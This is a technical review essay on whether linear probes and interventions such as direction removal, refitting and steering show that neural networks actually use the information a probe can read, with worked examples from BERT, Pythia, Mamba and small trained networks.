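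Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the damage from removal (the rank correlation is about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). But six labels are too few to rule out a relationship, and raw accuracy is a poor way to compare labels with such different baselines. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation in the same table rises to about 0.77. Some of this correlation could arise because larger sets of labels also led to the removal of more directions. Probe scores may still help predict use, although the phrase boundaries show that a high score doesn't guarantee it.

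Averages over all words also hide large differences between parts of speech. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing part-of-speech information (12 classes) cut its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT also predicted content words in place of many function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence.

The model may use a label in earlier layers even if removing it from the last layer has no effect. This may be true of phrase boundaries, since removing them from the middle layers somewhat reduced accuracy on hidden words. Removal from early layers is harder to interpret because later layers can rebuild the label from information that no linear probe could read, as a ReLU layer does with XOR. With the words visible, removing the 12-class part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy at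 later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

### The refitting objection

Many studies stop after one projection and conclude that the network needs the label if its performance drops and doesn't need it if performance stays the same. Jiang argues that neither conclusion is valid if a refitted probe can still read the label.

Suppose two activations both equal the label, so h = (y, y), and the fitted probe uses only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the label perfectly. The network fails if its later layers read the first activation, but its output doesn't change if they read the second. This example depends on how the probe is fitted, because a probe with an L2 penalty would weight the two copies equally, and projecting out its direction would remove both. However, real layers can store a label twice in many less obvious ways.

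Jiang tested this on four-layer networks with 128 activations per layer, including transformers, older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and two versions of Mamba, a newer architecture that updates a running state as it processes its input. The networks learned the bracket task, parity (detecting an odd number of ones), and a third task, tracking the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects. After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original chance-normalised accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In the bracket task, the deletion reduced the transformer's performance by almost a third, even though the refitted probe still recovered the depth perfectly.

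Jiang then used the repeated procedure, with a limit of 100 directions. The last two columns of this table give the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that it lost, averaged over four training runs:

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe afterwards | Chance | Loss, label removed | Loss, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
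| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% | 17% | 98% | 2% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% | 9% | 93% | 59% |

On parity and permutations, repeated deletion does far more damage than deleting a single direction, which caused a loss of at most 4.9%. The comparison with random directions makes it unlikely that the damage came from deleting too much of the layer, except in the bracket task. A fairer comparison for that task stops at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the probe's directions removed and 4% with random ones removed.

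However, the results are weaker evidence of necessity than they seem. The procedure brought a new probe down to chance within the limit in only three of 15 combinations of task and network, shown in the first three rows. In the LSTM, a new probe still reached 86%, so by Jiang's own argument the label was still available. The parity and permutation results in the table also come from the last layer, which is normally followed only by a normalisation step and the readout. The readout is itself a linear rule for the same label, so if no linear rule can recover the label, we should expect the readout to fail too, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

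One Mamba run on parity did not fit this expectation. After removing 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. Perhaps normalisation made the label linearly decodable again, or the readout used a rule that the probe failed to learn.

Jiang's objection is strongest against studies that find no effect, because the network may still have another copy to use after one deletion. A large drop in performance is more informative, and can be evidence that the network uses the deleted direction, provided that deleting random directions does much less damage. In the (y, y) example, if the network fails when the first activation is deleted, the later layers were using that activation, though the second might have been able to replace it.

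### Readable layers and influential layers

In Jiang's larger models, interventions had their largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate, which suggests that a label's readability doesn't show where the network uses it. In a Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers (98.8%), but deleting its direction lowered performance most at layer 7 (counting from 0), by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, the same deletion lowered performance by 46 points at layer 19 but by less than one point at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate. The drops varied by about 20 points between training runs, and they measure sensitivity to a single direction.

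*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap by inserting a difference in activations instead of deleting a direction. A language model talked with a partner whose level of expertise it had to infer. Expertise was most readable at layer 8, but the intervention had no effect there and began to affect the model only near layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations, which that model generated.

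A label can also depend on activations from which no probe can read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations at an object's position affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. The reason may be that each position first records only its own object, so the total depends on all the positions but is not contained in any one of them. By the time the total has spread to every position, the network has already collected it elsewhere.

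A probe curve that is at its maximum at every layer doesn't show which layers matter. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a full linear probe distinguished tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, probably because the tasks use different words. A probe restricted to one chosen direction was informative only in layers 0 to 15 and was perfect at layer 5, where intervening along that direction also had its largest effect. Without the intervention, the restricted probe would have left all 16 of those layers as candidates.

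*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then compares the features that a probe weights heavily with those that the model's output is most sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups changed the output much more often than removing features that only the probe weighted heavily. Part of this difference comes from the selection, since these shared features were chosen for their effect on the output.

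### When steering fails

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h′ = h + λŵ, to see whether the network's behaviour changes. Often it doesn't change, even when a probe reads that direction well. Jia and Mu could predict from a language model's activations whether it would ignore an error in its reasoning, correct it or follow it. But in 11,556 generated continuations, adding the probe's direction didn't change the model's reaction at any layer or strength they tested. Using eight directions at once changed the reaction in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

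Failed steering is even weaker evidence against use than a failed deletion. A probe's direction separates the classes despite noise, but it needn't be the direction in which activations change when the label changes. In the example with unequal noise, the probe points along (4, 1), while the class averages differ along (1, 1). Steering with the difference between class averages can work much better, as Qian and colleagues found with truthfulness.

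The intervention can also go wrong. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model's answer that failed a validity check set in advance, and rightly draws no conclusion from it. A later exploratory intervention greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. The same information can therefore strongly affect one output and barely affect another.

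### Strong features and important features

Even when a network depends equally on two features, one can take up much more of its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the networks reported both perfectly on new inputs.

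In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the readout each property explains. This reverses the usual probe by predicting activations from labels. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, but both affected the network's outputs. Adding the average difference between activations with and without a property could reverse every answer about that property without changing answers about the other. The hard property needed a smaller change because the activations for its two values are closer together.

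Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two main causes:

- **Learning order:** Networks usually learn the easy property first. Training on the hard one first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.
- **Several ways to compute the hard property:** XOR, for example, can be "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activations. After counting all such patterns and training the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

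Properties present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. But the bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The small networks slightly favoured the hard property when trained with both dropout and the Adam optimiser.

A well-fitted linear probe on this layer should score perfectly on both properties, since the network's own readout does. When researchers gave the probe only the two directions of highest variance, it still read the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. When both properties predicted a new label equally well, classifiers trained on the activations also tended to rely on the easy one.

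A feature's strength is also a poor guide to when the network is learning it. The easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that property, especially while it was learning the hard one.

### Dating use during training

An onset step marks when a probe can first read the information, but finding out when the network starts to use it requires an intervention at each checkpoint. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined both at eight checkpoints of six Pythia models, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, with four kinds of prompt. At each checkpoint, Xun fitted a linear probe for the correct answer, measured how well the model's own output identified that answer, and steered the model along the probe's direction.

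The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 at every checkpoint. In the largest model, the AUC of the model's own answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The probes could therefore read the label long before the model could reliably express it. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, was harmful in four and helpful in one. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal.

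The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is convincing, but the conclusion about causes goes too far. Steering never worked consistently, so the study doesn't show when the model starts using what the probe can read. At Xun's threshold, chance alone would produce about two clear effects among 48, so the five that appeared may mean little. However, the harmful ones all occurred in the first 2,000 steps, which makes them worth checking.

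The size of the push is also a problem. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. Xun found no response at other strengths either, which makes it less likely that the push was simply too weak, but the probe's direction may still have been the wrong one to push along.

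The study can't show when the information became readable either, because the probes were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint. Including an untrained model can make a large difference. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected a known signal into the activations of a 32B model and trained probes to decode it. Accuracy rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens of training.

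A better design would remove the label from the activations at every checkpoint, starting from step 0, and refit a probe to confirm that the label can no longer be read. It would then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The difference, plotted over training beside the probe curve, would show how much the network uses the label. This curve would still miss nonlinear copies of the label. It would also start late if the researcher measured only accuracy, because accuracy can't fall before the model has learned to do the task. Measuring the loss on the correct answer would detect smaller effects earlier.
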